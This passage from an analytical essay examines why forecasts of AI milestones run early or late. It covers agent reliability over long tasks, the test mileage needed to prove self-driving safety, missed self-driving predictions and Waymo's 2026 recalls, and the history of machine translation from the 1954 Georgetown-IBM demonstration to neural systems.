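The same arithmetic appears in measurements of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) found that METR's results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. On that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time would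 be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a somewhat steeper drop, with the 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

Steps aren't independent, though. An agent that noticed and repaired nine in ten of its mistakes would finish the 100-step job 90% of the time instead of 37%. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord concluded the same year that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. It shows that the success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as agents whose failure rates decline as they work.

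Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models, giving each a task and then a version with twice as many steps. In all four, the models did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer. A per-step success rate measured on short tasks can therefore be too optimistic for long ones, even before errors compound. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently, so a single success isn't much of a guide to reliability either.

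### Showing that a car is safe

If engineers built a car as safe as a human driver, they would still have to show that it was. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving this would take.

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If we treat this as a chance F of 0.0000000109 that any given mile ends in a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a self-driving car is at least this safe, testers need it to drive so many miles without a death that a car with the average human death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Solving (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F). The numerator is about −3.00 and the denominator is almost exactly −F, so n is 3.00/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at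 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had by then covered about 1.3 million miles.

A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if a car really was 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For a car only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury is enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate. All these figures assume that the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers keep changing the software.

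A clean early record is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe. A car ten times as deadly as the average driver would have a 90% chance of covering its first million miles without killing anyone. If a forecasting question requires proof of safety, the milestone could come years after the car became safe.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that an early Waymo car had given him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. He had thought then that the technology was very close. He explained the long wait since as a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". By that reckoning, going from 90% to 99% takes as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%, although the visible gain shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.9. Someone who watched only the percentages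 would keep expecting the job to finish soon.

Karpathy's rule would hold if each month of work removed the same fraction of the remaining failures. A team that removed 5% of them every month would cut its failure rate tenfold every 45 months, however low the rate already was.

Some evidence supports this pattern. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements, when the car leaves autonomous mode. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) used these reports to test reliability growth models, which software engineers use to predict how failures become rarer as they fix faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes fitting them to 51 months of Waymo's data. A review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), cites a study that found reliability growth at some manufacturers.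 In the review's own analysis, disengagements per mile change by a constant factor each month, which amounts to a march of nines if each month represents the same amount of work. But the analysis assumes that pattern, so it can't confirm it. Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety, as the 2020 paper warned.

Ord's calculation gives a similar result for AI agents. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months and failure rates are constant within tasks, each extra nine of reliability takes about two more years. Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years, which is also about two years each, though the match is probably a coincidence. Neither figure shows that each nine took the same amount of work, because a company can spend far more in one two-year period than in the one before.

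The rule fails if "work" means collecting data. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) examines how a simple neural network learns rare cases. Each example of a rare case pushes the network in the right direction. Common cases often have several correct answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, so they push the network in random directions. The useful pushes add up in proportion to the amount of data and the random ones only in proportion to its square root, so the network eventually learns the rare case, but learning a case that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much data.

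When there are very many rare cases, errors fall extremely slowly as data grows. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua estimated that cutting the error rate a hundredfold could take 10²⁰ times as much data. I would not take that number literally, because they work for Mobileye, which sells driving technology and promotes its own way around the problem, and their proof covers a much simpler network than a real car would use. Even in the textbook case, where the error rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data, each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as much data as the one before.

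Fixing failures one at a time may not add another nine of reliability, as in Koopman's 100,000-surprise world. The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that rare problems differ in kind, so patching one doesn't help with the others. Many are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign around. Twenty such yes-or-no details make more than a million combinations.

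The march of nines is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for a team that keeps improving one system by familiar means, but it can fail when a new method arrives. Patel objected to Karpathy that much of the decade went into teaching cars to see and to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, and that general AI models now come with those abilities. A car built on such a model might understand a stranger waving it on without any training on that scene. Karpathy was not sure how much of this ability the models would provide without further work, and said they still made plenty of mistakes.

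In Koopman's 100,000-surprise world, fixing each surprise as it appears over a billion miles adds 1% to the average distance between surprises. A method that handled nine in ten surprises, including ones nobody had seen before, would immediately increase that distance tenfold.

### When a list of obstacles is too long

There are 810,000 multiplication problems with two three-digit numbers. Memorizing the answers one by one would seem hopeless, but a child who knows long multiplication can solve them all.

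Forecasters can make the same mistake by listing the obstacles to a milestone as if each needed its own solution. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 50% chance of being overcome within five years. If they are independent, the chance of overcoming all ten is about 0.1%. If a single method would overcome them all, the chance is 50%. Multiplying the probabilities therefore gives a far too low estimate when the obstacles share a solution.

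When data is plentiful, a system is more likely to find a solution that covers many cases, because it can learn what they have in common. More data also leaves fewer types of situation unseen. If a million types of situation follow Zipf's law, a system that has seen 10,000 examples has a 47% chance that the next one will be of a new type. After 100 million examples, the chance is less than one in 100,000.

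Being able to check answers easily helps even more, because a system that is usually wrong can keep trying. The 100-step job that succeeds 37% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a reliable checker can pick out the success. Someone attacking a computer system can also retry until an attempt works. Retrying doesn't help if every attempt fails for the same reason, as happens when a system has a blind spot. Self-driving cars can't retry, because they have to get through each junction safely the first time.

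A clear score also helps, because it lets developers see whether a change worked and train a system by rewarding success. Ord noted that a computer could score all of METR's tasks automatically, and that such training works best on tasks of this kind. METR's researchers observed that agents seemed to struggle more in "messier" settings without clear feedback. Progress on scorable tasks may therefore be faster than a list of obstacles suggests, but a forecaster who applies the same trend to work without a clear score may be too optimistic.

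A task can partly meet these conditions. Driving produces enormous amounts of data, but most of it covers ordinary driving, and the score that matters most, deaths per mile, takes hundreds of millions of miles to measure.

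## Self-driving cars: forecasts that were too early

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself about 98% of the way. They worked the pedals throughout and steered the other 50 miles or so themselves. A driverless car would have had to handle those 50 miles too, and the public could not hail one until 2020.

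### From the desert to the street

In 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert between California and Nevada within ten hours. None of the 15 entrants finished, and the best covered about seven miles, according to Rinehart's (2024) *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*. DARPA doubled the prize, and in October 2005 five vehicles completed a desert course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won. In 2007 Stanford came second on a 60-mile DARPA course of mock city streets, where the cars had to obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and merge with other vehicles.

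Members of the Stanford team joined Google in 2009 to start the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Engineers had gone from covering seven miles of desert to finishing a complete course in less than two years, but it took 13 years to get from mock streets to paying passengers in one metropolitan area.

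Waymo's cars are Level 4 on the engineering body SAE International's scale of driving automation, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within a particular area. Many new cars now offer Level 2, which requires a person to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. No Level 5 car, able to drive anywhere in any conditions, exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

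### What companies and analysts promised

Rinehart and CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* collected forecasts from the years when expectations were highest.

| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2013 | Tesla would be making self-driving cars by 2016 | In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car seeming to drive itself, which a former engineer later testified to having helped stage |
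| Wang Jing of Baidu, 2015 | Chinese consumers would be able to get Baidu's self-driving cars by 2020 | Missed |
| Musk, January 2016 | Within two years, owners could summon a Tesla from across the country, and it would charge itself on the way | Owners still can't do this |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, around 2016 | Fully autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft closed its self-driving project in 2021 |
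| General Motors (GM) | Mass production of cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019 | GM disbanded Cruise, its self-driving company, in December 2024 |
| Ford | The same by 2021 | Ford gave up on Argo AI, its self-driving venture, in 2022 |
| Business Insider | 10 million autonomous vehicles on the roads by 2020 | Waymo's whole fleet had 4,488 cars in November 2026 |
| Musk, 2019 | Tesla would make a car with no steering wheel or pedals in about two years | Missed |

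In 2017, a list kept by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, contained 20 forecasts about self-driving cars by executives. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that eighteen of the target dates had passed by January 2026 and none of the forecasts had come true. If the executives had named dates they thought were as likely as not to be met, about nine should have come true. But all eighteen forecasts depended on the same technology, so they were likely to fail together, and they look more like one large shared mistake than eighteen separate ones.

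Even after earlier forecasts had failed, Musk said in July 2025 that Tesla would probably offer autonomous ride-hailing to about half the US population by the end of the year. When the year ended, Tesla's service for paying customers was running only in Austin, where it had started with 30 cars, and an employee still sat in the front passenger seat to step in if something went wrong.

### A sceptic's scorecard

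Brooks published his own dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

| Milestone | Not before | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day | 2021 | Brooks says that Cruise's service in San Francisco in 2023 didn't count, because staff were intervening |
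| Such taxis in 10 major US cities, in cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Not reached |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered something very like this in San Francisco by the start of 2025 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Below 8.5% for most of 2025 |

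Brooks judged in 2026 that his predictions had held up well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

The San Francisco service is the clearest evidence against Brooks's forecasts. He wrote that it looked and felt like what he had predicted, eight years early. He didn't count it as a simple miss because remote staff help the cars and the cars don't stop everywhere a human taxi driver would. He put it in a category for such cases, "hemming and hawing", which he had added only the year before. The distinction has some merit, but he drew it after seeing the outcome, and IIHS classes the same cars as Level 4. A strict scorer would mark the prediction wrong, and a very strict one might add that Waymo's Phoenix service opened a few months before 2021, although it covered suburbs rather than the city centre.

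A prediction of "not before 2032" also remains correct if the event happens much later. Someone who gave distant dates for everything would rarely be wrong about a slow technology. Brooks took more risk, since some of his dates were only three years away. He also judged his electric car prediction more strictly than his own rule required. Electric cars will not reach 30% of sales before 2027, so the prediction will technically succeed, but Brooks wrote that he had been "way too optimistic".

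### The situations that proved hard

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person monitoring the car was watching television on a phone. According to Rinehart, investigators also found that Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. People do that every day, so engineers did not need billions of test miles to find the situation they had missed.

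Later problems were rarer. Road works are awkward for a driverless car because cones and temporary signs override its usual behavior and can appear overnight. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars passing ramp-closure signs on the way in. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to a letter from the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). A recall of driverless cars usually means a software change.

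The software sometimes failed to detect closure signs and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, according to Quartz (2026). The second fault is harder to fix by adding a rule, because a car may have to enter a closed lane to avoid another danger, and engineers must decide in advance which risk matters more.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, despite the fix, Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. In the same week, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back freeway traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Waymo has also recalled its cars because they did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand, though human drivers know that such signals override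 a green light.

School buses caused similar trouble. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop arm and flashes its red lights. In 2025 Waymo updated the software in more than 3,000 cars because they might drive past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had documented 19 such incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

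Some failures are worse because every car runs the same software. Rinehart describes two Waymo cars hitting the same towed pickup truck within a few minutes of each other. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same odd mistake one after the other.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, caused a different kind of shared failure among Waymo's cars. When traffic lights go dark, drivers should treat the junction as if it had stop signs in every direction. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, but also to ask a remote worker for confirmation at some dark signals. It had planned for the rare case of one dark signal, but not for thousands in one day. The cars got through more than 7,000 that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions across the city.

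Brooks met a smaller problem outside his house on a steep San Francisco street. A FedEx driver was moving a nine-foot delivery for him onto the truck's lift gate, where it stuck out past the side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, while Brooks walked towards it to get it to reverse. He thought any human driver would have understood the scene and turned round. The car eventually did, and he suspects a remote worker helped.

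### Who saw these problems coming

*Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars*, by Lee Gomes, had already described several of these difficulties in MIT Technology Review in 2014. It reported that Google had not tested its cars in snow and that they would not obey a new traffic light if it was missing from their maps. Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, agreed that a car would not recognise a police officer at the roadside waving at traffic to stop. In 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet over the way its cars responded to police hand signals.

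Google's engineers knew about the problem. Waymo's later conduct suggests that they took it seriously, since the company opened in one area and added others slowly. Carmakers and analysts were still promising driverless cars by 2020 after the article came out. The warning did not stand out from everything else people were saying about the technology.

Forecasts for self-driving cars were too early partly because earlier warnings had soon looked too pessimistic. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. Google's cars were driving in ordinary traffic by 2010. A forecaster reading Gomes in 2014 therefore had a list of unsolved problems and a recent example of a problem thought to be very hard that was solved within six years. The list gave no way to tell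 whether recognizing a policeman's wave would also be solved that quickly.

In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2021) explained why he had expected driverless cars too soon. The early desert trials had convinced him that computing was at last about to change transport, although engineers had solved "only the easiest part of the problem". He also hoped to be right, because he disliked driving and expected to want a driverless car in old age. Many readers told him at the time that he was too early, but he defended his position because he had already taken it.

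Some commenters on his 2021 post made the opposite mistake. One argued that self-driving cars would still not happen because the current round of AI was "a crock". By then, Waymo had been running a driverless service in Phoenix for more than a year.

### Late 2026

Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. They passed half a million by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

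Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers in the same cities. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers after an adjustment for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 82% lower for all injury crashes and 95% lower for crashes that caused serious injury or death. Its total mileage is now close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would show a car to be as safe as a human driver. But Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and its software has changed many times over those miles.

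An independent study by IIHS researchers reached a similar but less dramatic conclusion. They counted reported crashes between 2021 and 2024 that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Injury crashes were 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so each crash has fewer people to injure.

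Neither comparison covers freeways, which account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Waymo's human benchmark leaves them out, and Waymo ran no driverless cars on them in the years IIHS studied. Waymo's worst problems of 2026 also occurred on freeways. The autumn incidents, in which its cars repeatedly drove into areas where people were working on the road, caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have shown up in crash statistics anyway.

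California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said earlier restrictions and fixes in May had failed to keep the cars out of closed lanes, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once for closed freeway lanes and once for police hand signals. It had already corrected the hand-signal fault when it filed the notice, but its only remedy for the closed-lane fault was to keep the cars off freeways.

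The cars also depend on people passengers never see. When a car can't work out what to do, it contacts a remote worker, who looks at its camera images and tells it how to proceed but doesn't steer it. Companies don't publish how often this happens, but Brooks wrote that people believe it happens every few miles. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

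### Why it took so long

Regulation is a weak explanation for the delay before 2020. Arizona passed laws to attract companies that wanted to test driverless cars, and in 2018 alone 15 states enacted 18 laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Rinehart. Driverless taxis did appear first in Arizona, the most welcoming state, but they should have appeared there well before 2020 if permission had been the main obstacle. Regulators have had more influence since then, through California's freeway order and the permits that, according to Brooks, Tesla appears unable to get in other cities.

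Developers also had plenty of money. By one estimate, total investment in autonomous vehicles had reached $160 billion or more by late 2022. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, Lyft gave up its own in 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen abandoned Argo AI in 2022, but they all did so after the technology had fallen behind schedule. High costs probably slowed the later spread of driverless taxis by leaving fewer companies to build them. Remote staff, cleaners and expensive sensors also reduce the saving from having no driver.

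That leaves technical difficulty as the best explanation for the delay up to 2020. Companies with plenty of money and friendly local laws could not make the cars reliable enough, and the company that came closest is still finding new faults after more than 270 million miles.

Companies' incentives to promise early explain why the public heard such optimistic dates. A commenter on Quiggin's post pointed to an account by the founder of Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company that had closed. In the commenter's summary, many of its competitors had attracted investors with features that worked only some of the time. Another commenter claimed to know someone at a large carmaker that had planned a nearly self-driving feature for its 2019 models and dropped it at the last minute. This rumour proves little, but it fits a pattern of companies publicizing plans and later dropping them with little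 notice.

Salesmanship can't fully explain these forecasts, though. Quiggin had nothing to sell, and the World Economic Forum also expected driverless vehicles to bring society $3.1 trillion in benefits by 2021. Companies spent billions on their own projects, which suggests that many executives believed what they said.

The length of the delay depends on what "self-driving" means. Brooks recalls that in 2018 people took it to mean a car that a family could own and send anywhere, with no human help. No such car is on sale in late 2026, so forecasts that put one on the market by 2020 were at least six years too early. The term now usually means a taxi service in a limited area with remote workers on call. A 2015 forecast that paying passengers would ride without a driver in one American city by the end of 2020 would have been correct.

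### A forecast still open

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, about the future of AI. One of its first questions was what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in cars with Level 4 automation or above in 2027 and 2030. The institute estimated that the share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%.

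Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes his reasoning. He first checked the wording, including whether SAE might redefine Level 4 before the question resolved and whether Tesla or Uber would publish figures as openly as Waymo does. Because the question relies on the SAE classification, a scorer doesn't have to settle Brooks's objection about remote staff.

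Mayland then assumed that the share would double every year. Starting from 0.27% in 2024, three doublings give 2.2% in 2027 and six give 17.3% in 2030. The experts' 7.3% for 2027 is 27 times the starting figure, so it requires the share to triple rather than double every year.

He thought the experts expected driverless taxis to spread as fast as AI was improving. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because a company has to build the cars and then deal with regulations in one city after another. He also ran a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. His figure could be too low if regulators were relaxed and Musk turned Teslas already on the road into driverless taxis, or too high if an accident led to a backlash, since even one year without growth would make a big difference.

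Waymo's growth has slowed since the panel answered. Its weekly rides grew 25-fold in the two years to April 2025, and eWeek suggested that at that rate they could reach a million by early 2026. Instead they roughly doubled in the following 19 months. That is slower than the experts' tripling and somewhat slower than Mayland's doubling, though California's freeway order had not yet had time to affect the numbers.

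## Machine translation: forecasts that were wrong in both directions

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences spelled with Roman letters, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page. The forecasts that followed were too optimistic, like later ones about driverless cars. Within ten years, some of the best-informed people in the field were too pessimistic.

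### The 1954 demonstration

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that the machine's dictionary held about 250 Russian stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules determined when the program swapped two words and which equivalent it printed. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" can mean "angle" or "coal". The program printed "angle" if the ending "-a" followed and "coal" if "-ya" followed.

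Georgetown's linguists had chosen the sentences, more than 60 in all. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal." There were no questions or negatives, and nearly every verb was in the third person. About 20 sentences covered other subjects. Reporters liked these best, but the team had written dictionary codes specially for them. The machine did produce the translations, but a bigger dictionary would not have let it handle other kinds of sentence.

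Newspapers quoted Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, as forecasting that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages. One newspaper also reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though Hutchins notes that nobody knows whether Dostert put it that way. On that estimate, the dictionary would grow 80-fold and the rules only 17-fold, so each new rule would have to cover far more words than each of the first six did. But later rules tend to cover fewer words, because the early ones handle the regular patterns and leave the exceptions.

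Some people saw the gap at the time. In the magazine Computers and Automation, Neil Macdonald compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight and said a vast amount of work remained. Georgetown's own researchers dropped the 1954 coding scheme after studying it for a few months.

Machine translation attracted funding in the 1950s, and Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that the field grew from the equivalent of about three full-time researchers in 1952 to between 200 and 250 at the end of 1958. Erwin Reifler of the University of Washington, one of the field's leaders, believed that researchers would before long solve the remaining linguistic problems for a number of important languages.

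### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was a logician and philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who had organised the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in 1952. He was then probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on the subject. His 1960 survey of the field included an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, in which he argued that the field's main goal was out of reach.

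Bar-Hillel imagined a short passage about a boy named John who looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. The passage includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers of English pick the enclosure without hesitating, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would allow a computer to do the same.

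He argued that readers choose correctly because they know how big things are. A toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. This is a fact about the world, so it doesn't appear in a dictionary or a grammar.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested working out the meaning of an ambiguous word from the words on either side of it, arguing that enough of them would make the meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this worked for intelligent readers, for whom people write books, but that nobody had shown it worked for machines. Neighbouring words can also mislead. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain exactly the same words, but the pen is a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second.

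Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He thought this amounted to supplying a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and no one had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

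Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur, and accepted that a whole article might not contain one. But as long as they occurred sometimes, he wrote, anyone who promised translations as good as a qualified person's would need a human editor to check the output. He concluded that high-quality translation could not be fully automated.

This last step is the weakest. In the main survey, Bar-Hillel defined high quality as the standard of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and said that he was comparing averages. A machine that mistranslated every such "pen" could still match that average if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere. To rule this out, he needed to know how common the hard sentences were, and he had just said that he didn't know.

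### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel thought his colleagues were optimistic because they had solved a large number of problems quickly. But these were the simplest problems, he argued, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research for decades, took up this idea from him as the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating early success as evidence that a project will eventually succeed.

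Bar-Hillel showed how percentages could lead people to underestimate the remaining work. Suppose a dictionary allows a few tens of thousands of combinations of English words for a Russian sentence of 20 words. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations left. The program has removed more than 99% of the possibilities, but the last four words may be the ones that require knowledge of the world. Other researchers had called a similar mistake the "80% fallacy", and Bar-Hillel thought the last 20% of the work would take many times as much effort as the first 80%. Karpathy makes much the same point about self-driving cars with his "march of nines".

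The fallacy is a good reason to reject Dostert's forecast but not a reason to expect a project to fail, since successful projects also start with easy problems. Bar-Hillel's own warning did not justify his claim that a few per cent of the work would remain beyond "every conceivable effort".

### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the US agencies funding the research wanted advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) stated that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation."

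The committee had good evidence about the systems of its day. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project had needed human editors to make its output useful, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. In one study, people reading unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The US Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translations, compared with $33 for outside translators. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

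These figures also showed that Bar-Hillel had been too optimistic about pairing machines with human editors. In 1960 he had recommended this approach and expected that, with a concentrated effort, translation centres could use it at competitive cost within three to five years. Later events showed that he had been too pessimistic about fully automatic, high-quality translation.

ALPAC did not conclude that machine translation was impossible. The committee thought it very unlikely that machine translation would arrive suddenly, but wrote that nobody could guarantee it would not. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but said it was "anybody's guess" when the necessary knowledge would come. The committee recommended funding research on language and computers as a science, whether or not it led to practical translation, and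 Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the 1966 ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and left the public with the message that the whole field was hopeless. The report's phrase "no predictable prospect" described what forecasters knew at the time, but it is easy to read as a prediction about the future.

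### A verdict in 1995

Thirty-five years after Bar-Hillel's argument, Elliott Macklovitch, who worked on tools for translators at a Canadian research centre, assessed how well it had held up. His paper, *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (Macklovitch, 1996), found that machines had at most 5% of the world translation market. They did well only in very narrow fields or where customers would accept lower quality. Programs that reasoned about the world existed only for toy examples.

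Macklovitch also asked whether anyone had found the radically new approach that Bar-Hillel had said the field needed. He considered statistical translation, which IBM researchers had described in 1990, but decided it only looked radical, because its goal was still a machine that translated on its own. He expected such machines to make at most a marginal contribution, "or at least not for many, many years to come." Google released a statistical translator to the public in 2006.

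Macklovitch's scoring was fair for 1995. But a forecast of "never" can't come true on any particular date, so every year without a good translator seemed to confirm it further. Macklovitch had seen the approach that eventually worked, but after thirty-five years of failure it looked like one more attempt.

### Learning from translators

IBM's researchers used a computer to count which words and phrases tended to correspond in the English and French proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, rather than trying to write down what words mean. To translate a French sentence, the program estimated how likely a candidate English sentence was in general and how likely the French sentence was as a translation of it. It then looked for the English sentence with the highest product of the two estimates. In the 1990 test, it produced acceptable translations of a little under half of 73 sentences.

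Learning from human translations avoids Bar-Hillel's obstacle because the translators have already resolved the ambiguity. When "pen" meant a playpen in an English text, the translator wrote the French word for a playpen. A program that learns from enough of these choices can copy many of them without a rule about the size of boxes.

Counting short phrases works poorly when the clue is several words away, or when word order decides the meaning, as in the two inkstand sentences. Neural translation, which became practical in the mid-2010s, handles these cases better. A neural network turns each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It then writes the translation one word at a time, estimating which word a human translator would have used next. Training adjusts the network over millions of sentence pairs to give higher probability to the words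 that translators chose.

The large language models that many people now use for translation learn from far more text, most of it untranslated. They acquire something like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply, although no one had to write it and it contains errors. Today's models interpret his toy box passage correctly, but this proves little by itself, since the passage has been famous for more than sixty years and was probably in their training data.

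### The dispute over human parity

Google's engineers reported in 2016 that their neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than the statistical system it was replacing. They had asked people to score translations of single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites from 0 to 6, and "errors" meant the gap between a system's score and that of human translators. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60% of the gap. From English to Spanish, the new system scored 5.43 and human translators 5.50.

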